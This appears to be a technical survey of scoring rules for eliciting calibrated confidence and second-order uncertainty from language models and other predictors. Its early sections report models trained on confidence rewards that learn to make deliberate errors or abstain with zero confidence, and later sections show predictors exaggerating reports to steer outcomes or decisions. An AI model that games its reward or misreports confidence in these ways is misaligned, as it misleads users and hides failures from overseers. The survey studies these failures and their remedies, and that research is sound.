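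They then tried the Brier score alone on HotpotQA, starting from a model that had already learned to answer the questions. Its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with confidence 0. Rewarding the model with one point for a correct answer plus the logarithmic score did not cause this collapse, although the resulting accuracy of 59.5 percent was somewhat lower than with RLCR.

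Tan and colleagues found that language models made deliberate errors on ordinary datasets even with a bonus for right answers. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random, which makes a question harder if the model needed those paragraphs to answer it.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
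| Brier or logarithmic score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One point plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| One point plus doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| One point plus Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

Doubling the Brier term reduced the number of right answers by 16 percent on easy questions, 45 percent on medium ones and 54 percent on hard ones, compared with rewarding right answers only. This roughly matches the theory, in which deliberate errors increase the expected reward only when the model is less than 50 percent sure. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0.

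A user might welcome that answer, but a model that stops attempting questions no longer learns from the ones it could sometimes get right. Tan and colleagues warn that developers may not notice, because overall accuracy can rise during training while the model stops attempting the hardest questions. Measuring accuracy separately for each level of difficulty would reveal the problem.

The incentive's effect varied by dataset. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the doubled Brier term reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every level of difficulty. On BigMath's mathematics problems it barely reduced accuracy, even on hard problems, where the model was right only about a third of the time and deliberate errors should have increased its reward. The reward can reinforce this strategy only after the model happens to use it during training, and Tan and colleagues leave open when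 this happens. They obtained largely similar results with Qwen3-4B and the small Gemma 4 E2B, which they trained on fewer datasets.

Meeting the three conditions does not guarantee that accuracy stays the same, either. A reward that Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid meets all of them, and it usually did little harm to accuracy. On easy DeepMath problems, however, Qwen2.5-3B was right only 33.1 percent of the time after training with the hybrid, compared with 53.1 percent after training on right answers only. The theory does not explain this drop, because a model cannot increase its reward under the hybrid by making deliberate errors.

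Another way to avoid deliberate errors is to keep the confidence reward from influencing the answer. Damani and colleagues tried this by applying the Brier score only to the text in which the model analyses and states its confidence. Accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 62.0 percent, but the calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. They suggest that learning to answer and to state confidence at the same time may help, or that a model already trained on right answers is a poor starting point.

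### Leaning towards over- or underconfidence

Training rarely brings a model exactly to the best report, and whether the model overstates or understates its confidence may depend on which error reduces the expected reward less. Under a reward that meets the three conditions, the slope of the expected reward is w(c)(p − c), where the weight w(c) is the slope of f(c) − g(c). If the weight rises with c, overstating the confidence by some amount reduces the expected reward more than understating it by the same amount, and if the weight falls with c, the reverse holds.

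RLCR's weight is always 2, so it penalizes the two errors equally. The Brier-log hybrid, which gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, has a weight of 1/(1 − c), which rises steeply as c approaches 1. Tan and colleagues also constructed families of rewards that penalize either error more than the other. One of these rewards, Overconfidence-4, has a weight proportional to 1/(1 + 4c). The table shows how much expected reward a model loses by misstating its confidence when the true probability is 0.7.

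| Reward | Loss from reporting 0.9 | Loss from reporting 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

In Tan and colleagues' experiments, models tended to be less overconfident when the reward penalized overconfidence more heavily relative to underconfidence. This was true for all three models, except Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many answers had an invalid format.

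Models rewarded only for right answers were the most overconfident. This reward does not depend on the confidence a model states, so it neither encourages overconfidence nor corrects the overconfidence the model starts with.

Tan and colleagues suggest that an asymmetric reward could be useful when a model is too limited, or too hard to train, to reach the best report. If overconfidence does more harm than underconfidence, as it might in medical diagnosis, the hybrid would be a natural candidate, provided it does not reduce accuracy as it did on DeepMath.

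### Scoring the confidence token

Reinforcement learning has the model state a confidence, scores it, and then makes high-scoring reports more likely. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use a more direct method. After the model has written its answer, the next token it writes is a confidence from 0 to 100 percent. ConfTuner takes the probability qᵢ that the model gives to each number i and computes the average squared error,

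Σ qᵢ(z − i/100)²,

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the average Brier loss over all the confidences that the model might have stated, so the training does not need to sample them.

If the answer is right with probability p, the expected loss is p(1 − p) + Σ qᵢ(i/100 − p)², where qᵢ is the probability that the model says i. The loss is lowest when the model always says the number closest to 100p. A model that is right two thirds of the time should therefore always say 67. If p is 0.5, a model that says 0 half the time and 100 half the time has an expected loss of 0.5, twice that of a model that always says 50.

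With squared error, the best permitted confidence is the one closest to p. Tan and colleagues show that with other strictly proper rewards, it is either the next one below p or the next one above it, but not necessarily the closer of the two.

ConfTuner's loss takes the answer as given, so it doesn't reward the model for changing its answer to a wrong one, but it also doesn't teach the model to answer better. Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on that dataset and four others.

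| Model | HotpotQA calibration error | Average over all five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.28 → 0.11 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.44 → 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.38 → 0.29 |

The improvement was large for two of the models but modest for Qwen2.5-7B. RLCR reached an error of 0.03 on HotpotQA with a model of the same family and size, but the two experiments used different prompts and training questions, so we can't tell from them which method is better. ConfTuner's training also carried over to verbal reports. When the models had to report confidence as "high", "medium" or "low" instead of a percentage, their reports separated right answers from wrong ones better than those of models trained with other methods.

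A model may state different confidences when it gives the same answer twice, which suggests that the stated number is an unreliable guide to its uncertainty. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) instead has the model answer the same question several times and derives confidence from how the answers are distributed over different meanings. Training on this quantity lowered the average calibration error over four datasets by up to 45 percent compared with methods that use a stated confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the stated number with a readout that training can adjust directly.

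### Several answers at once

A confidence of 0.4 in an answer does not show whether it has one strong rival with a probability of 0.35 or ten weak ones with 0.06 each. Asking an RLCR model repeatedly does not reliably show this either. Damani and colleagues added up the confidences that their model gave to different answers to the same question. Only one answer could be right, so coherent confidences would sum to at most 1. The sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets.

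Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended the RLCR reward to K different answers, each with its own confidence. The model earns a point for every right answer and loses the average squared error of the K confidences. With honest confidence, an answer that is right with probability p contributes

p − p(1 − p)/K

to the expected reward. This rises with p, so the model does best to list its K likeliest answers with their true probabilities. Deliberate errors do not pay, because each answer's Brier term has a weight of only 1/K. The report lies between a single confidence and a full distribution.

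Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers to each question in medical diagnosis, HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, and short programming problems. They compared it with an RLCR model that answered each question three times.

On the programming problems, the new model wrote an average of 1.38 correct programs out of three, compared with 0.89 for the RLCR model, and used about half as many tokens. Its first program was correct 48 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent. In medical diagnosis, it found more of the plausible conditions, but the share of cases in which its first answer was right fell from 55 to 43 percent. Its confidence in that first answer was well calibrated, with an error of 0.01.

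On HotpotQA, one of the model's three answers was right in only 27 percent of cases, so the three confidences should usually have added up to much less than 1. They tended to add up to 1 instead, and the calibration error of the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for RLCR. The reward does not favour confidences that add up to 1. Puri and colleagues attribute the pattern to a tendency that the model had before training and that persisted because the model did not explore enough alternatives.

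*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) similarly asks the model for a probability distribution over possible answers. Even without training, this gave better calibration than asking for a single confidence, and smaller models benefited most. Reinforcement learning experiments with this method used Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B.

The training experiments with RLCR, ConfTuner, multiple answers and the rewards of Tan and colleagues all used models with at most about 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models. The proofs hold for models of any size, but how close a model gets to the best report may depend on its size. Damani and colleagues also suspect that larger models are more likely to learn to make deliberate errors when those errors increase the reward.

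## Uncertainty about one's own probabilities

Someone who gives heads a probability of 0.5 may know that the coin is fair, or may know that it is a trick coin with either two heads or two tails and consider both equally likely. Looking at both sides would settle how the trick coin will land but would not help predict how the fair coin will land. A probability of 0.5 does not show which situation the person is in.

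A *second-order belief* is a probability distribution over what the true probabilities are. For the fair coin, it puts all its weight on a 0.5 probability of heads. For the trick coin, it puts half its weight on a probability of 0 and half on a probability of 1. Uncertainty is *aleatoric* if it would remain even for someone who knew the true probabilities, and *epistemic* if it comes from not knowing them. The uncertainty is entirely aleatoric for the fair coin and entirely epistemic for the trick coin.

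### One outcome reveals only an average

If the reward depends on the report and one flip, the expected reward of a report r is

0.5 · S(r, heads) + 0.5 · S(r, tails)

for both coins. Whatever report is best for the fair coin is therefore also best for the trick coin, so no reward based on one flip can separate the two beliefs.

Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Elicitability* (2023). In their main example, a regulator asks a drug company for a new drug's success rate, the share of patients it helps. The company has a second-order belief about this rate. The regulator can test the drug on a few random patients, too few to estimate the rate but enough to base a payment on.

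Their theorem concerns the average outcome distribution, which is the average of the possible outcome distributions weighted by the second-order belief. A reward can elicit exactly the features that this average determines, because a strictly proper score elicits the average itself and the expected reward of every report depends only on the average. With a single patient, the average outcome distribution is the mean of the success rate, so the regulator can learn only that mean.

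One outcome can reveal much more if it can take many values. Suppose an army numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and we will see the number of one randomly chosen tank. Consider a bet that pays 1 if the number is at most m, loses m if it is m + 1, and pays nothing if it is higher. If there are at most m tanks, the bet always pays 1. If there are more, its expected value is zero, because the m numbers that pay 1 offset the one that loses m. The bet's overall expected value is therefore the reporter's probability that there are at most m tanks. These probabilities for every m give the reporter's whole belief about the number of tanks, so a reward based on one tank can elicit it.

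Two different beliefs about the number of tanks always lead to different average outcome distributions, but two different beliefs about a coin often lead to the same distribution.

### Losses for second-order beliefs

In *evidential deep learning*, a neural network outputs a second-order belief directly. For a question with several categories, this is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which gives each category's average probability and how tightly the possible probabilities cluster around these averages. The training data typically contain one label per input. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) ask whether any loss computed from one label can make an honest second-order report optimal.

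A typical loss in this field has two parts. The first is an ordinary loss, such as the Brier loss, averaged over the reported second-order belief. For either coin, a report with average a and variance v then has an expected loss of

1/4 + (a − 1/2)² + v.

The best report has a = 1/2 and v = 0, which means certainty about the probability and is accurate only for the fair coin. The second part of the loss, which penalizes moving away from a uniform second-order belief, can make the best v positive. But it raises v by the same amount for both coins, so v reflects the weight of the penalty rather than the network's uncertainty about the probability.

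Bengs and colleagues conclude that no loss seems to elicit second-order beliefs the way strictly proper scores elicit probabilities. This is certain if second-order beliefs are unrestricted and the loss uses one outcome, because the two-coin argument applies to every such loss.

According to their own theorems, under certain conditions, there is no loss for which the truth even ties with other reports for best. One theorem assumes that the loss is nearly continuous and is always lower for the report that gives the observed category a higher average probability. This theorem is too strong as stated. For a yes-or-no outcome, the Brier loss of the average probability meets the condition, yet the truth is a best report under it, tied with every second-order belief that has the same average.

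Another condition covers losses that penalize claims of certainty too heavily. For a yes-or-no outcome, it implies that one report has a lower loss than another whichever outcome occurs, so nobody trying to minimize their loss would choose the higher-loss report, even if it were true.

Bengs and colleagues show that a similar problem affects *deep evidential regression*, in which a network reports a distribution over the mean and variance of a normal distribution. The loss includes the prediction error multiplied by a number that grows with the claimed certainty, so someone who knew the mean and variance exactly would get a lower loss by claiming to be less certain.

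### What a second flip adds

If we flip the same coin twice, the two results match with probability 0.5 for the fair coin and 1 for the trick coin. A reward for the stated probability of a match therefore distinguishes the two beliefs.

A strictly proper score on two flips can also elicit the variance of a second-order belief. Let θ be the unknown probability of heads. The probability of two heads is the mean of θ², so the score can elicit the mean of θ and the mean of θ² together. The variance of θ is the mean of θ² minus the square of the mean of θ. This is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the fair coin and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the trick coin.

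Azrieli and colleagues show in the same way that two trials of the drug are enough to elicit the variance of the company's belief about the success rate. If the variance is zero, the company claims to know the success rate exactly. Azrieli and colleagues extend this result to any experiment in which different true values lead to different outcome distributions. Two independent outcomes are enough to elicit whether the reporter claims to know the true value and, if so, which value they claim.

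A reward still cannot elicit the variance of θ alone. The expected reward is linear in the second-order belief however many times we flip the coin, so the mixture test applies. The variance of θ fails this test, as the variance of an outcome does, so the reporter has to state the mean as well.

In general, n trials elicit the means of θ, θ² and so on up to θⁿ. Azrieli and colleagues prove that no finite number of trials elicits the median or the mode of a belief about a success rate that can take any value from 0 to 1. Two beliefs illustrate the problem for two trials:

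| Belief about the success rate | Mean | Variance | Median and mode | Chance of two successes in two trials | Chance of three in three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 with probability 0.8, otherwise 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.197 |
| 0.6 with probability 0.8, otherwise 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.173 |

Each possible result of two trials has the same probability under both beliefs, so no reward based on two trials can elicit the median or the mode. A third trial distinguishes these two beliefs, but not some other pairs.

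The counting argument that Dearborn and Frongillo used for the mode of an outcome also applies to the most likely success rate. For any number of trials n, fixing the chances of all the results imposes n + 1 linear equations on a belief about the success rate. If more than n + 1 success rates are possible, two beliefs can satisfy the same equations but have different most likely rates, so a reward based on the n trials can't elicit the most likely rate. A similar argument shows that such a reward can't elicit the median.

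The result requires infinitely many possible success rates. If the success rate can take only k known values, k − 1 trials are enough to elicit the whole belief. If the belief has a smooth density, more trials elicit a closer approximation to it. Azrieli and colleagues show that with n trials, the total squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

### Fewer numbers, more outcomes

No reward elicits the variance of an outcome by itself if the reward depends on only one outcome. With two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂ from the same distribution, Casalaina-Martin and colleagues elicit it with the loss

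(r − (y₁ − y₂)²/2)².

As in the question about high or low variance, (y₁ − y₂)²/2 equals the variance on average.

This assumes that the reporter knows the distribution of outcomes. For someone who has a second-order belief instead, the best report is the outcome's variance averaged over the distributions that they consider possible, which measures their aleatoric uncertainty. The variance of a second-order belief measures epistemic uncertainty, so the two move in opposite directions here:

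| | Fair coin | Trick coin |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance of one flip, given what the reporter knows | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Best report under the two-flip loss | 0.25 | 0 |
| Variance of the second-order belief | 0 | 0.25 |

The last two rows always add up to the row above them.

Extra outcomes can often replace extra numbers in the report. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues work out several such trades:

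| Feature | Options |
|---|---|
| Variance | 2 numbers with 1 outcome, or 1 number with 2 outcomes |
| Chance that k independent draws from n categories all agree | n − 1 numbers with 1 outcome, or 1 number with k outcomes |
| Fourth central moment | 4 numbers with 1 outcome, 3 with 2, or 1 with 4 |
| Ninth central moment | 9 numbers with 1 outcome, 4 with 3, or 1 with 9 |

Grouping the terms of the formula gives the options for the central moments. For the nth central moment, k + 1 numbers are enough with n/k outcomes, rounded up. Jia's theorem shows that n numbers are necessary with one outcome, but the best intermediate tradeoffs between numbers and outcomes are mostly unknown.

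Extra outcomes do not always help. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues construct a feature of beliefs about three categories that a reward based on any finite number of outcomes cannot elicit if the report is a single number, at least if that number and the feature are smoothly related. Two probabilities determine the feature, so one outcome is enough if the report contains two numbers.

The shorter report can make learning easier. Suppose an ecologist wants to use a region's rainfall to predict the diversity of its wildlife, measured by the chance that two random animals belong to the same species. A model trained with a loss based on one animal at a time would have to learn the probability of every species in every region, but a loss based on pairs of animals lets it learn that chance directly.

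Most datasets contain only one outcome for each input, so Casalaina-Martin and colleagues suggest pairing outcomes from very similar inputs. They tested this on simulated data whose mean followed a wave and whose variance was always 1. They fitted one straight line directly to the variance, using neighbouring data points as pairs. For comparison, they fitted separate straight lines to the means of y and y² and calculated the variance from those. With enough data, the direct method was much more accurate. The simulation favoured the direct method, because a straight line can represent a constant variance but not a wave.

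### Training a model on pairs

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, use pairs to train models that estimate their own lack of knowledge. The title compares the model to a student in an exam: a student who does not know the answer gains from looking at someone else's, while an expert does not. The method has four steps:

1. Collect two independent answers to each question, for example from two different people.
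2. Train a model to predict the first answer, and then to predict the second after seeing the first. The loss is the logarithmic score for the pair.
3. To test a possible answer, find the probability a that the model gives it as the first answer.
4. Show the model that same answer as if someone else had given it, and find the probability b that the second answer will be the same.

The estimated variance of the answer's true probability is a(b − a). For the fair coin, a and b are both 0.5, so the variance is 0. For the trick coin, a first flip of heads means the next will also be heads, so b is 1 and the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

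The formula works because ab is the model's probability that both answers will be this one. The model in the earlier example gives an answer a probability of 0.7 because it cannot tell apart two equally common kinds of question, for which the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5. If it is calibrated for pairs, it gives two such answers in a row a probability of (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53, so the estimated variance is 0.53 − 0.7² = 0.04, which is the actual variance of 0.9 and 0.5.

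Johnson and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated for pairs of answers exactly when, across questions it treats as alike, its probabilities for single answers are right on average and it reports the correct variances and covariances of the true probabilities. Training on pairs with the logarithmic score rewards this calibration because the score is strictly proper.

The variance also limits how far the model's probability can be from the true one. If a calibrated model gives heads a probability of 0.5 with a variance of 0.0005, then the true probability is within √(0.0005/0.05) = 0.1 of 0.5 for at least 95 percent of such coins. For yes-or-no outcomes, one can calculate valid limits from a separate set of paired answers, even for a poorly calibrated model and without assumptions about the true probabilities.

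A model that writes text can choose among so many sentences that even a true one may have a very low probability. Johnson and colleagues therefore measure confidence by the ratio a/b, which is 1 for the fair coin and 0.5 for the trick coin. If the model is calibrated, the chance that a given answer has a true probability of zero is at most 1 − a/b. The trick coin reaches this limit, since "heads" is impossible half the time.

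### Tests of pair prediction

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs. More than 50 people sorted each photograph into one of ten categories, and the researchers treated the share who chose a category as its true probability for that photograph. They trained the models on a related dataset, then on half of these photographs, using two random labels at a time, and tested them on the other half. They also made a harder version by adding categories and scrambling the centre of each photograph.

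The table compares each method's estimate of its squared error with the actual squared error, added up over the categories.

| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated error, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair prediction | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |

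The ensemble's uncertainty, measured by how much separately trained networks disagree, did not increase on the harder version. Evidential deep learning underestimated its error by a factor of eight or more. It was also less accurate, at 88.5 percent compared with 94.9 percent for the other two, so part of the gap may come from a poorly fitted network rather than from its loss.

The pair-prediction model in the table uses a network designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs. With an ordinary network, the estimated error was 0.052, somewhat lower than the actual error of 0.068.

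In another test, a language model with 19 million parameters learned to make true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number". It had learned the early digits but not the 2,506th. Seeing someone else state that this digit was spelled "seven" made the model about ten times as likely to say so itself, which gave a confidence of 0.09. For the statement that the digit was even, the confidence was 0.53. These values are close to the one-in-ten and one-in-two chances that such guesses are true, although the model's probability of saying each sentence was less than 3 percent.

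Over the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was usually below the limit of 1 − a/b. The confidence sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and occasionally reached 10,000 or more when a sentence was malformed. Johnson and colleagues recommend rejecting answers whose confidence is far above or below 1. On this task, the model answered more often and made fewer false statements with their filter than with earlier methods.

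They also trained a model to imitate experts crossing a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. The experts always knew where the patch was, but the model could see it only half the time. When the patch was hidden, filtering by confidence made the model reject every path across the lake and go around the lake instead.

*Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) extends pair prediction to numerical outcomes. Suppose a model cannot tell apart two equally common kinds of day, with mean temperatures of 10 and 20 degrees and a variance of 4 each. The total variance is 29. For a calibrated model, the covariance between the two predicted outcomes is 25, the part of the total variance that comes from not knowing which kind of day it is. The paper tests the method on simulated data and on measurements from a wind tunnel and a sound-absorbing room.

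### Higher-order calibration

In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) ask for the whole second-order belief instead of its variance. A model is *higher-order calibrated* if, among all inputs that receive the same second-order report, the true probabilities are distributed as the report states.

Suppose a model estimates from X-rays that a patient has a 50 percent chance of needing a cast. The scans that get this estimate may all be ambiguous, with doctors evenly split on each one. Alternatively, half of them may clearly show that a cast is needed and the other half that it is not, but the model does not distinguish between them. With one doctor's opinion per scan, the data look the same in both cases. With two independent opinions per scan, the doctors disagree on half the scans in the first case and on none in the second.

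With k labels per input, one can extend pair prediction by training a model to predict the whole set of labels. One can also start from an ordinary model, group inputs that get similar predictions, and collect k labels per input for a sample from each group. The distribution of label shares across the sample then serves as the group's second-order report.

For yes-or-no labels, Ahdritz and colleagues show that this recovers the first k moments of the true probabilities, the same moments that k trials can elicit in the drug example. Two labels are therefore enough to estimate the average of p(1 − p), a common measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Estimating the entropy takes more labels, because entropy is not a polynomial in p and approximating it well with one requires higher moments.

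Recovering the whole second-order belief takes many more labels. Even if a model predicts sets of k yes-or-no labels perfectly, the guarantee allows an average gap of up to 1/(2√k) between the reported probabilities and the true ones. This is 0.1 with 25 labels and 0.05 with 100. The method also needs more inputs when more combinations of labels are possible. With ten categories, there are 55 combinations of two labels and 92,378 combinations of ten.

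Ahdritz and colleagues tested the grouping method on CIFAR-10H with 100 groups. Estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate with more labels, and using more than two helped considerably. The photographs with mostly epistemic uncertainty tended to show objects from odd angles or very close up. People recognised these objects easily, so a better model could too. The photographs with mostly aleatoric uncertainty were often blurry, and people disagreed about what they showed.

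### When there is no second outcome

All these methods need fresh outcomes from the same distribution. Scientists can repeat an experiment, and several annotators can label the same picture. A developer who trains a small model to imitate a large one can sample the large model's answer to the same question repeatedly. In the last two cases, though, the true probabilities describe the annotators' labels or the large model's answers. If all the annotators make the same mistake, a model can predict their labels with no epistemic uncertainty and still be wrong about the picture.

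Foglia and colleagues prove that a model trained on pairs made by copying a single outcome recovers only the total uncertainty. In the temperature example, the covariance would be 29 instead of 25, because two copies of one measurement are always equal.

Ahdritz and colleagues note that a patient has only one health outcome. An election likewise has only one winner, so a reward based on the result cannot distinguish a forecaster who knows the race is a toss-up from one who knows nothing about it. Pooling similar elections would provide more outcomes, but differences between the elections would then look like chance.

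A factual question usually has only one right answer, which stays the same each time the question is asked. The true probability that a given answer is right is therefore either 0 or 1, as with the trick coin. If the model's confidence in the answer is q, its second-order belief assigns probability q to the value 1 and 1 − q to the value 0. The variance is q(1 − q), which is 0.21 for a confidence of 0.7. All the uncertainty is epistemic, and an ordinary confidence already expresses it, so a second-order report is unnecessary.

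A digit of π is fixed, but sentences about it can vary because two people who know the digit may describe it differently. When a model predicts such sentences, pair prediction can therefore separate its uncertainty about the wording from its uncertainty about the digit.

### Beliefs as sets of probabilities

Some people think someone who knows little about a coin need not have a precise second-order belief. They represent that person's belief about the coin as a set of probabilities, such as every value from 0.2 to 0.7, without saying which are more likely.

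A report's expected loss can differ across the distributions in a set, so the theory needs a rule for choosing the best report. Bailie and Derr (2025), in *Property Elicitation on Imprecise Probabilities*, choose the report whose highest expected loss over the set is lowest. A feature of the set is elicitable if, for some loss function, the feature's true value is the best report under this rule. Developers use the same rule in some machine learning methods when they want a model to work well under several possible data distributions.

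Bailie and Derr show that a best report exists if the possible reports form a closed and bounded set and the loss never jumps upwards at a point as the report changes. There is only one best report if the set is also convex and the loss is strictly convex in the report. Squared error meets these conditions when the reports form a closed interval. Bailie and Derr also give necessary conditions for a feature to be elicitable, but leave sufficient conditions open.

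Such a loss elicits the ordinary feature of one distribution in the set, the one whose minimum expected loss is largest. For the Brier loss, this is the distribution with the largest p(1 − p), so the best report is the probability in the set closest to one half. If the set runs from 0.6 to 0.9, the best report is 0.6. If it runs from 0.2 to 0.7, the best report is 0.5, the same as for someone who knows that the coin is fair.

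No other loss elicits the width of the set under the worst-case rule. If the same report is uniquely best for two sets, it is also uniquely best for their union, because any other report has a higher worst-case loss on each set and so on the union. The sets from 0.2 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.8 both have a width of 0.3, so a loss that elicited width would make 0.3 the best report for their union, which has a width of 0.6.

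## Conditions on the outcome and the training that the theorems assume

The theorems assume that a report cannot change the outcome, that someone observes the outcome and judges it correctly, and that the reporter maximises expected reward. Each of these assumptions can fail, and some of the failures can be fixed.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's probability r that a bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. Let the probability of a run after the report be 0.49 + 0.3r. The only honest report is 0.7, because it is the only value of r that equals the resulting probability of a run (0.49 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.7).

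Under the Brier score, the honest report has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.210. A report of 0.85 raises the probability of a run to 0.745, and its expected loss is 0.745 × 0.255 + (0.85 − 0.745)² = 0.201. The system therefore does better by exaggerating, because making a run more certain lowers the expected loss by more than the error in the report raises it.

The bank run is an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, though with a different formula. They show that such exaggeration is normal. Write f(r) for the probability of the event after the report r, and G for the convex curve that defines the score. The expected reward is then G(r) + G′(r)(f(r) − r). Setting its derivative to zero gives

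r − f(r) = f′(r)G′(r)/G″(r).

The left side is the error in the report. For the Brier score, the right side is f′(r)(r − 1/2), which is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105 in the example. An honest report strictly between 0 and 1 can be best only if the report has no influence at that point or if G′ is zero there, which for the Brier score happens only at 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the probability of such a coincidence is zero.

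For a yes-or-no event, the error under the Brier score is at most half the steepest slope of f. Oesterheld and colleagues estimated errors for five outcomes by simulating 948 random linear influences. The distance between the best report and the true probabilities averaged 0.10 and was more than 0.138 in a quarter of cases.

One repair is to choose a score for which G′/G″ is small everywhere. If G′(r) = e^(Kr), this ratio is 1/K, so raising K makes the error arbitrarily small. But a large K also makes the stakes very uneven. Keeping the error below 0.01 when the slope of f is 0.3 requires K to be 30, and the score then penalises a small error near 2/3 about 150 times as heavily as the same error near 1/2. A model trained on it could be much worse at predicting probabilities near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially,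 and that with three or more outcomes no score gives the guarantee.

Even for a yes-or-no event, the reporter may have several honest reports to choose from. In the original bank example, the honest reports are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The exponential score above favours a report near 0.9, which makes a bank run likely, while its mirror image favours one near 0.1.

Another remedy is to hold the outcome probabilities fixed while improving the report. Suppose the system first reports 0.5. The probability of a run is then 0.64, so developers retrain the system to report 0.64. This changes the probability to 0.682, and further rounds give 0.695, 0.698 and so on towards 0.7. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated retraining and gradient descent of this kind lead to honest reports under suitable conditions, as do prediction markets in which each trader has little weight. If there are several honest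 reports, the one the process reaches depends on the starting point, so the system does not choose it for its score.

Reinforcement learning on outcomes that follow the model's own published reports offers no such protection, because it makes a report more likely whenever a high reward followed it, for whatever reason. Training only on past outcomes avoids this, but *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways in which a model could still come to exploit its influence. The model might search over possible predictions for the one with the highest expected score. Competition between models might select those whose predictions come true. A model trained on past outcomes might also generalise badly once it can affect events.

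A developer can also have the system predict what would happen if nobody read its prediction, for instance by publishing most reports and scoring only a random few that stay secret. Honest reports are then best again, but they describe what would happen without publication, which may not be what readers want to know.

### Predictions that guide a decision

Hudson suggests asking for predictions conditional on each possible response, since a prediction affects the outcome through the response. But if someone uses these predictions to choose an action, no one observes the outcomes of the other actions. A company that blocks an agent's plans when the agent predicts too much damage never learns how much damage those plans would have done.

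Othman and Sandholm gave an example in 2010 in which an expert gains by misreporting. Action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.25, and a decision maker takes whichever action the expert says is more likely to succeed. The expert receives the logarithmic score for the action taken. An honest expert gets ln 0.5 = −0.693 on average. If the expert says that A succeeds with probability only 0.2, the decision maker takes B, and the expert's expected score rises to −0.562 because B's failure is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved that, with a single expert, no score that treats all outcomes alike guarantees honesty about the best action if the decision maker always takes the action with the best prediction.

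Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, restore honesty by randomising the decision. Every action has some chance of being taken, and the decision maker divides the score for the action taken by the chance of taking it. The expert's expected reward is then the sum of the expected scores for all the actions, so steering the decision no longer changes it. Suppose the decision maker takes A 99 percent of the time and B 1 percent of the time. B's score is multiplied by 100 when B is taken, which exactly offsets how rarely that happens.

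Chen and colleagues also prove that a market with several experts gives them a strict incentive to be honest about every action only if the decision maker takes each action with nonzero probability. The probability of the preferred action can be as close to 1 as desired, but not equal to 1. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a disastrous action even occasionally, and that training on actions with tiny probabilities requires enormous amounts of data.

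According to *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012), the expert's expected score is still linear in the belief when the report influences the choice of action. The belief in this case is a table of outcome probabilities for each action, and the usual characterisation by convex functions applies to it.

If the decision maker will not randomise, the expert can recommend an action instead. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that a reward can then make it strictly best to recommend the best action and state its expected benefit honestly. The reward cannot also make it strictly best to be honest about anything else in that action's outcome, such as the variance or the probability of a particular result. Rewarding accuracy about these would favour actions with predictable outcomes. Suppose the best action has four equally likely outcomes, and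 another action has a bad outcome for certain. If the expert predicts honestly, a Brier-type score of 2p(y) − Σp² averages 1/4 for the best action and 1 for the bad one.

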